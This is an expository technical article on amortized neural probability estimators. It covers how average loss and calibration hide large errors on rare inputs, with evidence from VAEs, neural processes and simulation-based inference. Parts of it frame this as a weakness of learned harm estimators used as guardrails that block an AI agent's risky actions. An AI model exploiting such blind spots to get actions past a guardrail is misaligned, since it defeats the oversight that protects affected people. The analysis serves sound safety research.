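# Amortized probability estimates on rare, high-stakes inputs

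## Fast learned probabilities and why average accuracy says little about rare inputs

Amortized inference computes probabilities quickly by doing most of the computation in advance. Developers first train a neural network on many example problems. The network, called an *amortized estimator*, then outputs a probability or a whole probability distribution for any new problem in one pass. The older approach, *per-input inference*, makes a fresh calculation for each input by optimization, sampling or simulation. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) explain in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* that the name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes an asset by gradually writing off its initial cost; here the asset is the trained network.

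Scientists use such networks to analyse data that arrive too fast for slower methods, and some AI safety proposals would use them to estimate whether an AI system's next action is harmful. In the safety use, the inputs that lead to catastrophe may be too rare to noticeably affect average accuracy, which is what training and the usual tests measure.

For example, a surveyor might spend a day visiting a house and looking up recent sales nearby to work out a likely price range. A property website can train a network on a million past sales, then use it to output a range for any address in a fraction of a second. The two ranges will probably be close for an ordinary three-bedroom house. For a converted lighthouse, the surveyor can take longer and search for comparable buildings, while the network has only what it learned from its training data, which included perhaps two lighthouses.

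Suppose an AI agent is about to run a command on a hospital's patient database. A reviewer has two hypotheses: the command archives old records, or it deletes live ones. After reading the logs, the reviewer applies Bayes' rule and gets updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, of 0.9 for the first hypothesis and 0.1 for the second. If harm has probability 0.001 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%. A *harm estimator* is a learned model that outputs the 8% directly, and a *guardrail* is a run-time check that blocks the action when the estimate passes a threshold. Yoshua Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* suggests amortizing the posterior calculation behind such a guardrail, and lists how to correct for the learned predictor's errors as an open problem.

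### What the speed costs

The case for amortizing is strongest when the same estimation problem recurs many times. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues cite a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each needing its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. In a small test on a spatial model with one unknown parameter, they also compared neural methods with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long chain of samples whose distribution approaches the posterior. One MCMC run took about a minute, while the neural methods took a few dozen milliseconds each after a few minutes of training on 160,000 simulated datasets. On 1,000 test datasets, MCMC's 90% intervals contained the true value 89.6% of the time, and those of three of the neural methods contained it between 87.7% and 91.3% of the time. They judged the neural methods slightly worse overall, in part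 because of the *amortization gap*, the extra error from using one shared network instead of the best answer for each input.

To say how wrong a distribution is, statisticians often use the *KL divergence*. It measures how far one distribution is from another, in units called nats, and is zero only when the two agree. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and estimated probability q it is

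KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) compares an amortized network with MCMC on a posterior with eight separate peaks. The network took 0.82 seconds per task and ended 0.273 nats from the true posterior, while MCMC took 2.76 seconds and ended 0.254 nats away. The network was about three times as fast and only slightly less accurate, but both comparisons use typical test problems.

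### How training weights a rare region

Write p(·|x) for the correct distribution given input x, and q(·|x) for the network's output. A common training method minimizes the average over inputs

L = E_x [ KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ) ].

The developer can do this without knowing p(·|x), by drawing pairs of inputs and outcomes and penalizing the network by −ln q(outcome|x). The average penalty over many pairs differs from L only by an amount that does not depend on the network.

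Now take a *rare region*, a set of inputs R with very small total probability r. The average splits into two parts:

L = r × (mean KL inside R) + (1 − r) × (mean KL outside R).

So the region R contributes only r times its mean error to the loss. Suppose the true probability of harm in R is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.01. The error on each input is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats, which is large. But if r is one in a million, the region adds only about 0.0000016 nats to the loss, too little for a developer to notice on the training curve.

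Real training also uses a finite sample, which adds to the weighting problem. A training set of 160,000 inputs, the size in the spatial example above, has about a 15% chance of containing at least one input from a region this rare. A test set of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance. So the region usually contributes nothing to the measured loss.

### Calibration on average and calibration in a region

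A developer might hope that a separate check of the probabilities would find the error. The standard one is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated harm estimator that scores a thousand requests at 10% will see harm in about a hundred of them. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sums up the disagreement:

ECE = E [ | P(harm | score) − score | ].

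The tester estimates the ECE by sorting inputs into bins by score, then averaging the gaps between each bin's mean score and observed frequency, with more weight on fuller bins. In the worked example, the gap is 0.49 and the region's probability is one in a million, so the region can add at most 0.00000049 to the ECE. It may add less, because its inputs share a bin with all other inputs scored near 0.01, and slight overestimates on those inputs can offset the underestimate in the region.

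Such cancellation can hide much larger errors. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe a model that reports 70% confidence for every input but is right 50% of the time in one group and 90% of the time in another of equal size. Its ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 0.2 in both groups. They propose a variant of the ECE that groups inputs by how densely the data surround them as well as by confidence, and here it equals 0.2. Grouping by density does not always help, however. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes a toy problem in which two regions with different error rates fall into the same bin of density and confidence, so their errors still average out.

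What a guardrail needs is *conditional* calibration, meaning correct probabilities for each kind of input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, define the error at a single input as

δ(x) = E [ Y − f(X) | X = x ],

where f(x) is the model's stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A negative δ means the stated probability is too high at that input. They estimate δ by averaging the errors of neighbouring inputs, in a representation that they train to bring inputs with similar errors together. Across 12 language models and four benchmarks, many models were overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others in ways that the overall score understated. In the 18 worst combinations of model and benchmark, the worst-calibrated group held 41% of the test examples on average. That is strong evidence that average calibration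 can miss a great deal, though it concerns large groups. The method would struggle with small ones, since the variance of its estimate at x grows as the neighbours thin out, and a rare input has few neighbours.

Another approach is *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once. One definition, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), measures the largest value of | E [ (Y − h(X)) × c ] | over a class C of weighting functions c, where h(X) is the model's score. If C includes the function that equals 1 inside the rare region and 0 outside it, the value for that function is r × 0.49, which is again 0.00000049. The definition stops errors in different subgroups from cancelling, but it still multiplies each subgroup's error by its size. To find the rare failure, a tester has to divide by r, which means measuring the frequency of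 harm inside the region, and that requires examples from it.

### Weighting errors by what they cost

Log loss and calibration scores don't account for the severity of a harm, which matters when comparing the rare error with a mild, common one. In the common error, the network outputs 0.01 on the 10% of inputs where the true probability of harm is 0.02. In this example, an ordinary harm causes a loss of 1 unit and the catastrophe in the rare region causes a loss of a million.

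| | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| True probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Network's output | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence on each such input (nats) | 0.0039 | 1.61 |
| Added to the average loss (nats) | 0.00039 | 0.0000016 |
| Added to the ECE, at most | 0.001 | 0.00000049 |
| Cost of one harm | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost the network misses, averaged over all inputs | 0.001 | 0.49 |

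The common error is about 240 times worse by average loss, but the rare error is 490 times worse by missed expected harm. The rare error is worse on this second measure whenever the catastrophe is more than about 2,000 times as bad as an ordinary harm. For a guardrail with a 5% threshold, correcting the common error would change no decisions, because 0.01 and 0.02 are both below the threshold, while correcting the rare error would block every action in the region.

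Multiplying each training example's loss by the severity of the harm at stake restores the right ranking in principle, but it does nothing for a region with no training examples.

### Sampling rare cases on purpose

*Importance sampling* deals with the shortage of examples. Instead of drawing inputs from their natural distribution p, the tester draws them from another distribution g in which the rare event is common, and then reweights each draw:

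P(harm) ≈ (1/N) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/g(x_i), with each x_i drawn from g.

Here h(x_i) is 1 if input x_i leads to harm and 0 otherwise, and the ratio p/g removes the bias that g introduced. In the worked example, harm from the rare region has a total probability of 0.5 in a million. Estimating it to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take some 200 million draws. If g instead puts half its draws in the region, and nothing outside the region leads to harm, each draw from the region has a weight of 0.000002. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 land in the region and about 250 lead to harm, which gives 250 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.0000005, the right answer, with a typical error near 5%. But the tester has to know roughly where the region is. If g never produces inputs from it, the estimate is zero, and the sample contains no sign of the error.

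The same formula can also correct an amortized posterior for a single input. The draws are then hypotheses or parameter values θ, the network's posterior q(θ|y) replaces g, and the weight is p(y|θ) × p(θ)/q(θ|y) for observed data y. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, offer this as an optional step after their network's fast answer and report that it can improve accuracy. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, make it the second of three stages. They accept the network's answer when a dataset resembles the training data, try importance sampling when it does not, and run MCMC if the weights are unreliable. They judge reliability by the heaviness of the tail of the largest weights, since a few huge weights mean that the network's posterior largely missed the hypotheses that matter. This procedure reserves per-input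 inference for difficult cases, provided that the first stage recognizes them.

### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

A rare input has a small but real probability under the training distribution, like the lighthouse among the million house sales. With enough data, the network would train on many lighthouses, and the loss would push it towards the right answer. An *out-of-distribution* input has little or no probability under the training distribution, like a houseboat on a website whose records cover only buildings. Its weight in the loss is effectively zero, so more training data from the same source would not help. The two can be impossible to tell apart from a finite sample, because the sample may contain neither.

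The first stage of Li and colleagues' procedure tests whether a dataset is out of distribution. It reduces the dataset to a few summary numbers, measures how far these lie from the training average relative to the training data's spread, and by default flags anything farther out than 95% of the training datasets. The rule necessarily flags some datasets that are merely unusual, but this only adds computing time. A rare dataset whose summaries happen to lie near the average is more worrying for safety, because it passes the test. Li and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better posterior.

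### Small weight permits large error without forcing it

The derivation shows that a network could be badly wrong in a rare region while barely raising its training loss, but not that it will be. If q matched the correct answer on every input, it would minimize the average loss under any weighting that gives every input some weight, a property that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call average optimality. The weights matter only when limited capacity, data or training time keeps the network from matching the correct answer everywhere. Even then, it may do well on rare inputs by applying what it learned from common ones. For example, learning how floor area and location affect prices also teaches it something about lighthouse prices.

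A network trained across many problems can be more accurate than a calculation done separately for each one. In another experiment, Shreshtth and colleagues generated regression problems whose true coefficients came from a small set of possibilities. With five possibilities, the better of two amortized networks had a squared error of 0.043, against 5.03 for a standard regression fitted to each problem separately, because the network had learned the set and the separate regressions could not. With 50 possibilities, each accounting for about 2% of problems, the advantage shrank or vanished, and the two networks' 95% intervals contained the true values only 32% and 62% of the time. The larger set made each possibility rarer and the whole task harder, so we can't tell from this experiment which change made the results worse.

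Evidence from image classifiers is more directly about rarity. Xiong and colleagues examined 504 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared accuracy on images from sparse and dense parts of the data when the model gave both similar confidence. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, and the models were generally less accurate on the sparse images. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales all of a model's confidence scores by one learned number, had no noticeable effect. The models also seemed to have memorized the sparse images more: accuracy fell by 31.67% from training to validation data on sparse images and by 0.6% on dense ones.

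Studies of distribution shift give more reason for hope, though their findings are disputed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for a wide range of models and datasets, accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with accuracy on familiar data, though it is substantially lower. If that held everywhere, improving average accuracy would also improve accuracy on unusual inputs. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break this relationship and even reverse it, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Both papers still average accuracy over whole shifted datasets. The sparse group in the tests by Xiong and colleagues made up a fifth of the images, so it was about 200,000 times more common than the one-in-a-million region above.

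## Variational autoencoders and neural processes: what sharing one network costs

Researchers can measure more directly how much error comes from using one shared network for every input by studying a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a model that learns to generate data such as images. They compute the best available answer for a single image and measure how far the network's answer falls short of it. Comparing a classifier's outputs with labels does not separate this error from the rest.

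A VAE treats each image x as generated from a few dozen hidden numbers, written z. The prior for each hidden number is a standard normal distribution. The *decoder* network takes values of z and outputs a probability for every possible image. The *encoder* network takes an image and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the hidden numbers that might have produced it. The correct distribution is the posterior p(z|x), but computing it exactly requires integrating over all possible values of z for each image. The encoder is an amortized estimator that replaces this calculation with one pass through the network. It usually outputs only a mean and a variance for each hidden number.

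Developers train both networks to maximize the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

ELBO(q) = E_q [ ln p(x, z) − ln q(z|x) ] = ln p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

They can estimate the first form without knowing the posterior. In the second form, the ELBO equals the image's log probability minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the correct posterior. This divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the training loss in the previous section. In this order, a variance half the correct value adds less to the divergence than one double the correct value, so training favours overconfident answers.

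### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

An encoder's answer can be wrong because the permitted form is too simple, or because the network did not find the best answer of that form. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two errors. Write q* for the best distribution of the permitted form for one particular image. Then

- approximation gap = KL( q* ‖ p ) = ln p(x) − ELBO(q*)
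- amortization gap = KL( q ‖ p ) − KL( q* ‖ p ) = ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)

and the two add up to the total error, KL( q ‖ p ), which they call the inference gap.

For example, suppose an image has two hidden numbers, and in the correct posterior each has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The encoder can't represent correlation, so the best it can do is give each number a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This leaves an approximation gap of −½ × ln(0.36) = 0.51 nats, and the estimate for each number taken alone is overconfident. If the encoder uses these variances but puts one of the means at 0.6 instead of 0, this adds an amortization gap of ½ × 0.6²/0.36 = 0.50 nats, for a total error of 1.01 nats.

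### How large the gaps were on images

Cremer and colleagues searched for each image's q* without using the encoder. They started from the prior, the bell curves assumed before seeing the image, and adjusted the means and variances by gradient steps to raise that image's ELBO. They stopped after ten consecutive 100-step averages of the ELBO failed to beat the best earlier average. If the search ended too early, the true amortization gap is larger than the one they reported.

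Calculating the approximation gap also requires ln p(x). They estimated it with two sampling methods and took the higher result, because both methods tend to underestimate it. A check on simulated images suggested that the estimates were accurate to about 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and 1 nat for the hardest.

They trained one set of models with the simple distribution described above and another with a flexible distribution, which passes the samples through learned transformations. The table gives the gaps in nats, averaged over 1,000 training images for each of the first two datasets and 100 for the third.

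| Dataset | Approximation gap, simple form | Amortization gap, simple form | Approximation gap, flexible form | Amortization gap, flexible form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortization gap was about half of the total error on the digits and 72% of it on the photographs. On the photographs, the flexible form nearly eliminated the approximation gap but did not reduce the amortization gap.

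The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder is trained too. Cremer and colleagues found that training a decoder alongside a simple encoder produces posteriors that a simple distribution fits well. On the digits, the approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.63 nats as they enlarged the decoder from no hidden layers to four. A harm estimator would not benefit in this way, because training it doesn't change the correct probability of harm.

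These figures are averages, so they may hide large errors on a few images. They also come from small models from 2018, so the sizes of the gaps matter less today than the method used to measure them.

### Whether a larger encoder helps

A more powerful encoder can narrow the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues went from 200 to 500 units in each hidden layer, the gap with the simple form fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing. The flexible distributions also narrowed the gap, because their transformations add parameters to the encoder. With one fixed decoder and a deliberately weak encoder, switching from the simple form to a flexible one cut the amortization gap from 43.2 to 12.9 nats, while the approximation gap fell by only 1.5.

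But these results are for training images. On held-out clothing images, Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, and that the larger encoder gave noticeably worse answers than an encoder with a flexible distribution.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argued in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that developers should often restrict the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input images during training, so that the encoder has to give similar answers for similar images. The other caps the size of the encoder's weights. On test images of digits, the total inference gap was 11.3 nats with a large encoder, 8.5 with an ordinary one and 6.3 with an ordinary one trained partly on noisy images. The model's log probability for the test images also improved by about half a nat at each step.

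However, on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the same noise treatment improved the log probability by 1 nat but slightly widened the inference gap, from 12.0 to 12.6 nats. So restricting the encoder can improve the model without making its posteriors more accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible, since a larger encoder can fit its training images more closely and still do worse on new ones. The restriction may still hurt accuracy on rare inputs, and test averages would not show this. Shu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder trained with noise gives each image a weighted average of the correct answers for the training images, with the nearest weighted most heavily. An isolated test image therefore gets its answer from the nearest training images, however far away they are. This works well if the posterior changes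 slowly over that distance, but badly if the isolated image's posterior is very different from theirs.

### Refining the answer for each input

A different repair keeps the encoder but treats its output as a first guess. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, modelled documents as word counts. For each document, they refined the encoder's mean and variance with 100 gradient steps on that document's ELBO. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. On a large set of news articles, refining the encoder's output only at test time lowered test perplexity from 396 to 355. Refining it during training as well lowered test perplexity to 331.

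The second improvement came from the decoder. In ordinary training, the decoder learns from the encoder's estimates, so poor estimates early on can push it towards a poor model. Refinement gives it better estimates to learn from.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, found that the benefit of training with refined answers varies greatly between datasets. The average log probability of test images rose by 128 nats on photographs of house numbers, 24 nats on clothing and 0.2 nats on handwritten characters. Their own method reuses the intermediate answers that refinement normally throws away, which added another 15 nats on the house numbers. They also describe two variants by other researchers. One trains the encoder to give starting points from which refinement works well, and the other trains a network to propose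 each refinement step.

Importance sampling can limit the damage from a poor encoder. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, fit models of how drugs act in different patients. Their encoder proposes likely values for each patient's hidden parameters, and the algorithm draws importance samples from a heavier-tailed distribution around that proposal. They prove that the estimates for the whole population converge to a stationary point of the true likelihood, usually a local maximum, without assuming anything about how well the encoder is trained. The guarantee applies in the limit of many iterations, and it covers the population's parameters but not the posterior of any one unusual patient.

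All these repairs need a formula for p(x, z) to score a proposed answer for one input, and the decoder supplies it. A harm estimator trained only on labelled examples has no such formula, so its developers would need a separate model of how harm comes about before they could refine an estimate this way.

### Three costs of neural processes

In most VAEs, researchers can only approximate the correct posterior. *Gaussian processes* allow a stricter test, because their posterior has an exact formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Given noisy measurements of a curve at n points, such as temperatures along a road, it gives a mean and variance for the curve's value at any other point. The exact calculation takes time proportional to n³.

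A *neural process* is a network that learns to imitate this calculation in time proportional to n. It turns each pair of location and reading into a list of d numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict the temperature elsewhere. In *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, Young (2026) derives an upper bound on the average KL divergence between the exact prediction and the prediction from one class of neural process, and traces the error to three sources. In this analysis, "more data" means more measurements in the problem at hand, not more training problems.

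**Label contamination.** In the exact formula, the variance depends on where the thermometers are but not on their readings. The neural process mixes locations and readings before it estimates the variance, so its stated uncertainty changes with the readings when it should not. Young's bound on this effect is proportional to

σ²/n + κ,

where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and κ is the largest variance that the curve can have before any measurements. The noise averages out as n grows. The curve's own ups and downs do not, because nearby temperatures rise and fall together.

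To test this, Young trained a neural process, kept the locations fixed and redrew the readings many times. As the number of measurements rose from 5 to 1,000, the part of the effect that came from noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008, but the part that came from the curve stayed near 0.21.

A network that predicts variance from the locations alone would avoid this problem, but that design is right only when all the curves come from one known Gaussian process. If some roads have smoother temperature curves than others, the readings help to identify the kind of road, so the variance should depend on the readings too.

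A list of d numbers can't fully describe how the thermometers are laid out, which creates an information bottleneck. For curves along a line, the part of the bound that comes from limiting the description to d numbers falls as e^(−cd²) for very smooth curves, where c is a positive constant, and as 1/d³ for a common rougher kind. The remedy for this is a longer list. Averaging also loses some information about the layout, and Young does not bound that loss. Trained encoders captured the patterns of variation that contribute noticeably to typical curves and lost those that contribute almost nothing, as one would expect from training on an average loss.

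With averaging, the amortization gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Young shows where the gap comes from with an example in which d = 1 and the road runs from 0 to 1. The encoder gives each location on the left half of the road a positive number, and gives its mirror image on the right the negative of that number. Thermometers at 0.10 and 0.90 therefore average to zero, and so do thermometers at 0.45 and 0.55. But the first pair is far more informative, and the correct posterior variance of the hidden number is 0.30 for that pair and 0.94 for the second. The network receives the same average in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

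*Second-order pooling* fixes this by averaging products of the encoder's numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In the example, these products are squares, which are large for the spread-out pair and small for the clustered one. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With d = 3 and 50 measurements, Young measured an average gap of 0.0082 nats under ordinary averaging and 0.0016 under second-order pooling. With 500 measurements, the gaps were 0.0014 and 0.000028.

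Young's bounds are averages over problems drawn from the Gaussian process, so they do not show how the error is spread between common and unusual layouts. In the two-thermometer example, suppose that 99 in 100 problems have the spread-out pair and one has the clustered pair. The single answer with the lowest average KL divergence is a variance of about 0.30. That is almost exactly right for the common layout but only a third of the correct value for the rare one, where the network is badly overconfident. The error is 0.23 nats on the rare layout and 0.002 on average. More training would not help, because averaging discards the difference between the two layouts.

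### Evidence on rare and unfamiliar inputs

Cremer and colleagues, both groups led by Shu, and Young all report their main measurements as averages over images or problems. More recent work on *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to describe a neural network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, also usually reports averages. For example, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an amortization gap for each activity pattern, then averages it over the dataset.

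Krishnan and colleagues measured how the encoder's error varied with the number of rare words in a document, counting a word as rare if it appeared in fewer than 5% of the training documents. For 20,000 Wikipedia articles, they compared each article's rare-word count with the KL divergence between the encoder's answer and the refined one. Articles with more rare words tended to have a larger divergence. The rank correlation was about 0.88 on training articles, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, and it was also positive on held-out articles.

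They also varied the vocabulary while keeping the number of training articles fixed. The more rare words they included, the more the model gained from refinement during training. They attribute this to the encoder needing many passes through the data to learn what a rare word implies. Making the encoder deeper did not solve the problem, but giving rare words more weight in its input usually helped.

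This is the most direct evidence here that amortized answers get worse as inputs get rarer, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the correlation may reflect article length. Long articles contain more rare words, and they also tend to have narrower posteriors, so the same error in the mean produces a larger KL divergence. Second, a word found in 4% of articles is rare only compared with ordinary vocabulary, so an article with many such words may be quite typical of Wikipedia.

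Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, provide evidence on out-of-distribution inputs through a method for detecting them. They keep the decoder fixed, refine the encoder's answer for one image and use the improvement in the ELBO, which is in effect the amortization gap for that image, as a warning score. They trained one VAE on clothing and another on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then tested each on seven kinds of unfamiliar image. When they refined the means and variances directly, a random unfamiliar image scored higher than a random familiar one between 64% and 100% of the time across the 14 tests, where chance is 50%.

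The gap is usually larger on unfamiliar images, and refinement both improves the answer and gives a sign that the first one was poor. Refinement took less than 0.3 seconds per image. The weakest results were for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with 64% on photographs of scenes and 69% on faces. Xiao and colleagues attribute these results to textures that resemble those of the training images. A small gap means only that the encoder agrees with the decoder, and both may be wrong about an unfamiliar image.

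None of these studies sorts familiar inputs by their probability under the training distribution and reports the gap for each group, as a test of rare inputs would require. The gap is easy to compute for each input, but the probability is harder to obtain. The VAE's own estimate would be a poor guide. Xiao and colleagues found that the model trained on CIFAR-10 usually gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than photographs of the kind it was trained on.

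## Simulation-based inference: overconfident posteriors and data the simulator never produced

Scientists can simulate many systems whose outcome probabilities they can't calculate. An epidemic simulator, for example, turns an infection rate and a recovery rate into daily case counts. Calculating the exact probability of one series of counts would require summing over every chain of infections that could have produced it. *Simulation-based inference* uses simulated runs instead of this calculation to estimate the parameters behind real data. Researchers choose the parameters for each run, so they can check how often a network's estimated ranges contain the true values. They can't do this check with photographs, because nobody knows the true hidden numbers behind them.

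### Neural posterior estimation step by step

The most common amortized method is *neural posterior estimation* (NPE), which has four steps:

1. Draw parameters θ from the prior, such as an infection rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1.
2. Run the simulator with these parameters to produce a dataset x.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and train a network q(θ|x) to give high probability to the parameters that produced each dataset, by minimizing the average of −ln q(θ|x).
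4. Feed the real data into the trained network, and use its output as the posterior.

None of these steps needs a formula for the *likelihood* p(x|θ), the probability of the data given the parameters. The third step minimizes the average loss from the first section, with parameters in place of outcomes. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss gives the exact posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce.

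*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for this method. The network usually has two parts. A *summary network* compresses the dataset into a short list of numbers, and an *inference network* turns that list into a distribution over the parameters.

### How often posteriors were too narrow

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested whether the resulting posteriors are too narrow. They used *expected coverage*. For each posterior, the 95% region is the smallest set of parameter values that holds 95% of the probability. They drew parameters θ_i from the prior, simulated a dataset x_i from each, and calculated

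coverage = (1/n) × (number of cases in which θ_i lies inside the 95% region for x_i).

To find each region, they evaluated the posterior on a grid of parameter values and searched for the density cutoff that leaves 95% of the probability above it. If the regions contain the true parameters in 880 of 1,000 cases, the coverage is 88% and the network is overconfident. If the coverage is at least 95%, they call the network conservative.

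Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence the worse error because a region that is too small can rule out the true value, while one that is too large only fails to rule out some false ones. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which has a chapter based on this study, connects the argument to Karl Popper's view that science works by disproving false hypotheses. Guardrails have a similar asymmetry, since a guardrail that wrongly rules out the hypothesis under which an action is harmful lets the action through.

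The study covered two amortized methods, NPE and neural ratio estimation. The latter trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones. The study also covered five per-input methods. Three were sequential neural methods, which work on one dataset at a time and concentrate later simulations on the parameter values that look most plausible so far. The other two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data fall close to the real data.

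The seven test problems included an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predators and prey, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee conservative posteriors. Hermans and colleagues plot coverage for each combination of method, problem and number of simulations, but do not calculate an overall rate of overconfidence.

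The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the per-input ones, which is evidence against the idea that amortization causes unreliable posteriors. Hermans and colleagues suggest that a sequential method can make its own errors worse, because later rounds don't simulate parameter values that an early round wrongly excluded. However, none of the per-input methods had access to the true likelihood, so the results don't show how amortized methods compare with MCMC on an exact likelihood. The problems also had at most three unknown parameters.

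Checking 100,000 posteriors from amortized networks took hours to a few days, while checking 300 from the per-input methods took months because each one required a new run of the whole procedure. Faster testing also lets researchers correct overconfident regions. If the 95% regions have 88% coverage, a researcher can find the higher stated level whose regions have 95% coverage and report those regions instead. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks also consistently raised coverage, although the average could still be overconfident.

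### One wrong posterior among many good ones

Expected coverage is an average over simulated datasets, so it has the weakness described in the first section. Suppose one dataset in 1,000 is of an unusual kind for which the network's 95% regions never contain the true parameters. If coverage is exactly 95% on all the others, the average is 0.999 × 95%, or about 94.9%. With 5,000 test datasets, the random error in the measured coverage is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the drop caused by the unusual datasets. Even with 100,000, the drop is only 1.4 times the random error, and slightly overwide regions for the other datasets could cancel it. Hermans and colleagues warn that expected coverage guarantees nothing about any single posterior.

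*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct posterior has an exact formula. Each of ten unknown parameters has a standard normal prior, and the simulator adds noise with variance 1 to each. The correct posterior for each parameter has a mean of half the observed value and a variance of 0.5. When all ten observed values were close to 2, the NPE posterior had almost no variance.

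A single value of 2 is ordinary here, since the simulated values have a standard deviation of about 1.4. But a dataset of ten such values lies farther from the centre than about 97% of simulated datasets. The network therefore already failed on data that the simulator rarely produces, well short of data that it would almost never produce. This is one artificial problem, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

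Li and colleagues describe two tests that examine the posterior for one dataset at a time. One requires extra simulations for each dataset and a network trained on inputs twice as long. The other trains classifiers to tell the network's posterior samples from correct ones, and its results can depend heavily on how the researcher builds the classifiers.

### Parameters that the network ignores

Coverage also doesn't show whether a network ignores the data. If a network returned the prior for every dataset, its 95% regions would contain the true values 95% of the time, because the true values come from the prior.

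*Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen for some parameters. Suppose that, early in training, the summary network's numbers contain information about the infection rate but none about the recovery rate. The inference network learns to ignore the uninformative numbers and returns the prior for the recovery rate. Changing those numbers then has no effect on the loss, so the summary network gets no signal to make them informative. Training can stay close to this state for a long time.

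They define the *representation gap* as the information about the parameters that the summary loses:

gap = I(θ; x) − I(θ; s(x)),

where I is mutual information and s(x) is the summary. The lost information resembles that in Young's two-thermometer example, except that this network could preserve it with better training. Their diagnostic measures how well linear combinations of the summary numbers reproduce each direction in parameter space, and reports the worst correlation. If that is close to 1, the summary has kept nearly everything needed to estimate the parameters.

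The repair is *auxiliary supervision*, an extra loss that trains some of the summary numbers to predict the posterior mean of each parameter. This gives the summary network a direct training signal even when the inference network doesn't use its output. In tests on one artificial and four real-world problems, it closed the existing gaps in all but one. The extra loss doesn't change the posterior that the network is meant to learn, and training still uses only simulated data, so it doesn't protect against real data that differ from the simulations. The diagnostic is a correlation across many datasets, so it can miss information that the summary loses only on a few rare ones.

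### When the simulator is wrong

All the tests above assume that real data come from the same process as the simulated data. This assumption fails under *misspecification*, for example when a simulator leaves out faulty sensors, reporting delays or people who stop paying attention. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, also count an inaccurate prior as misspecification, because the prior determines which datasets the network trains on.

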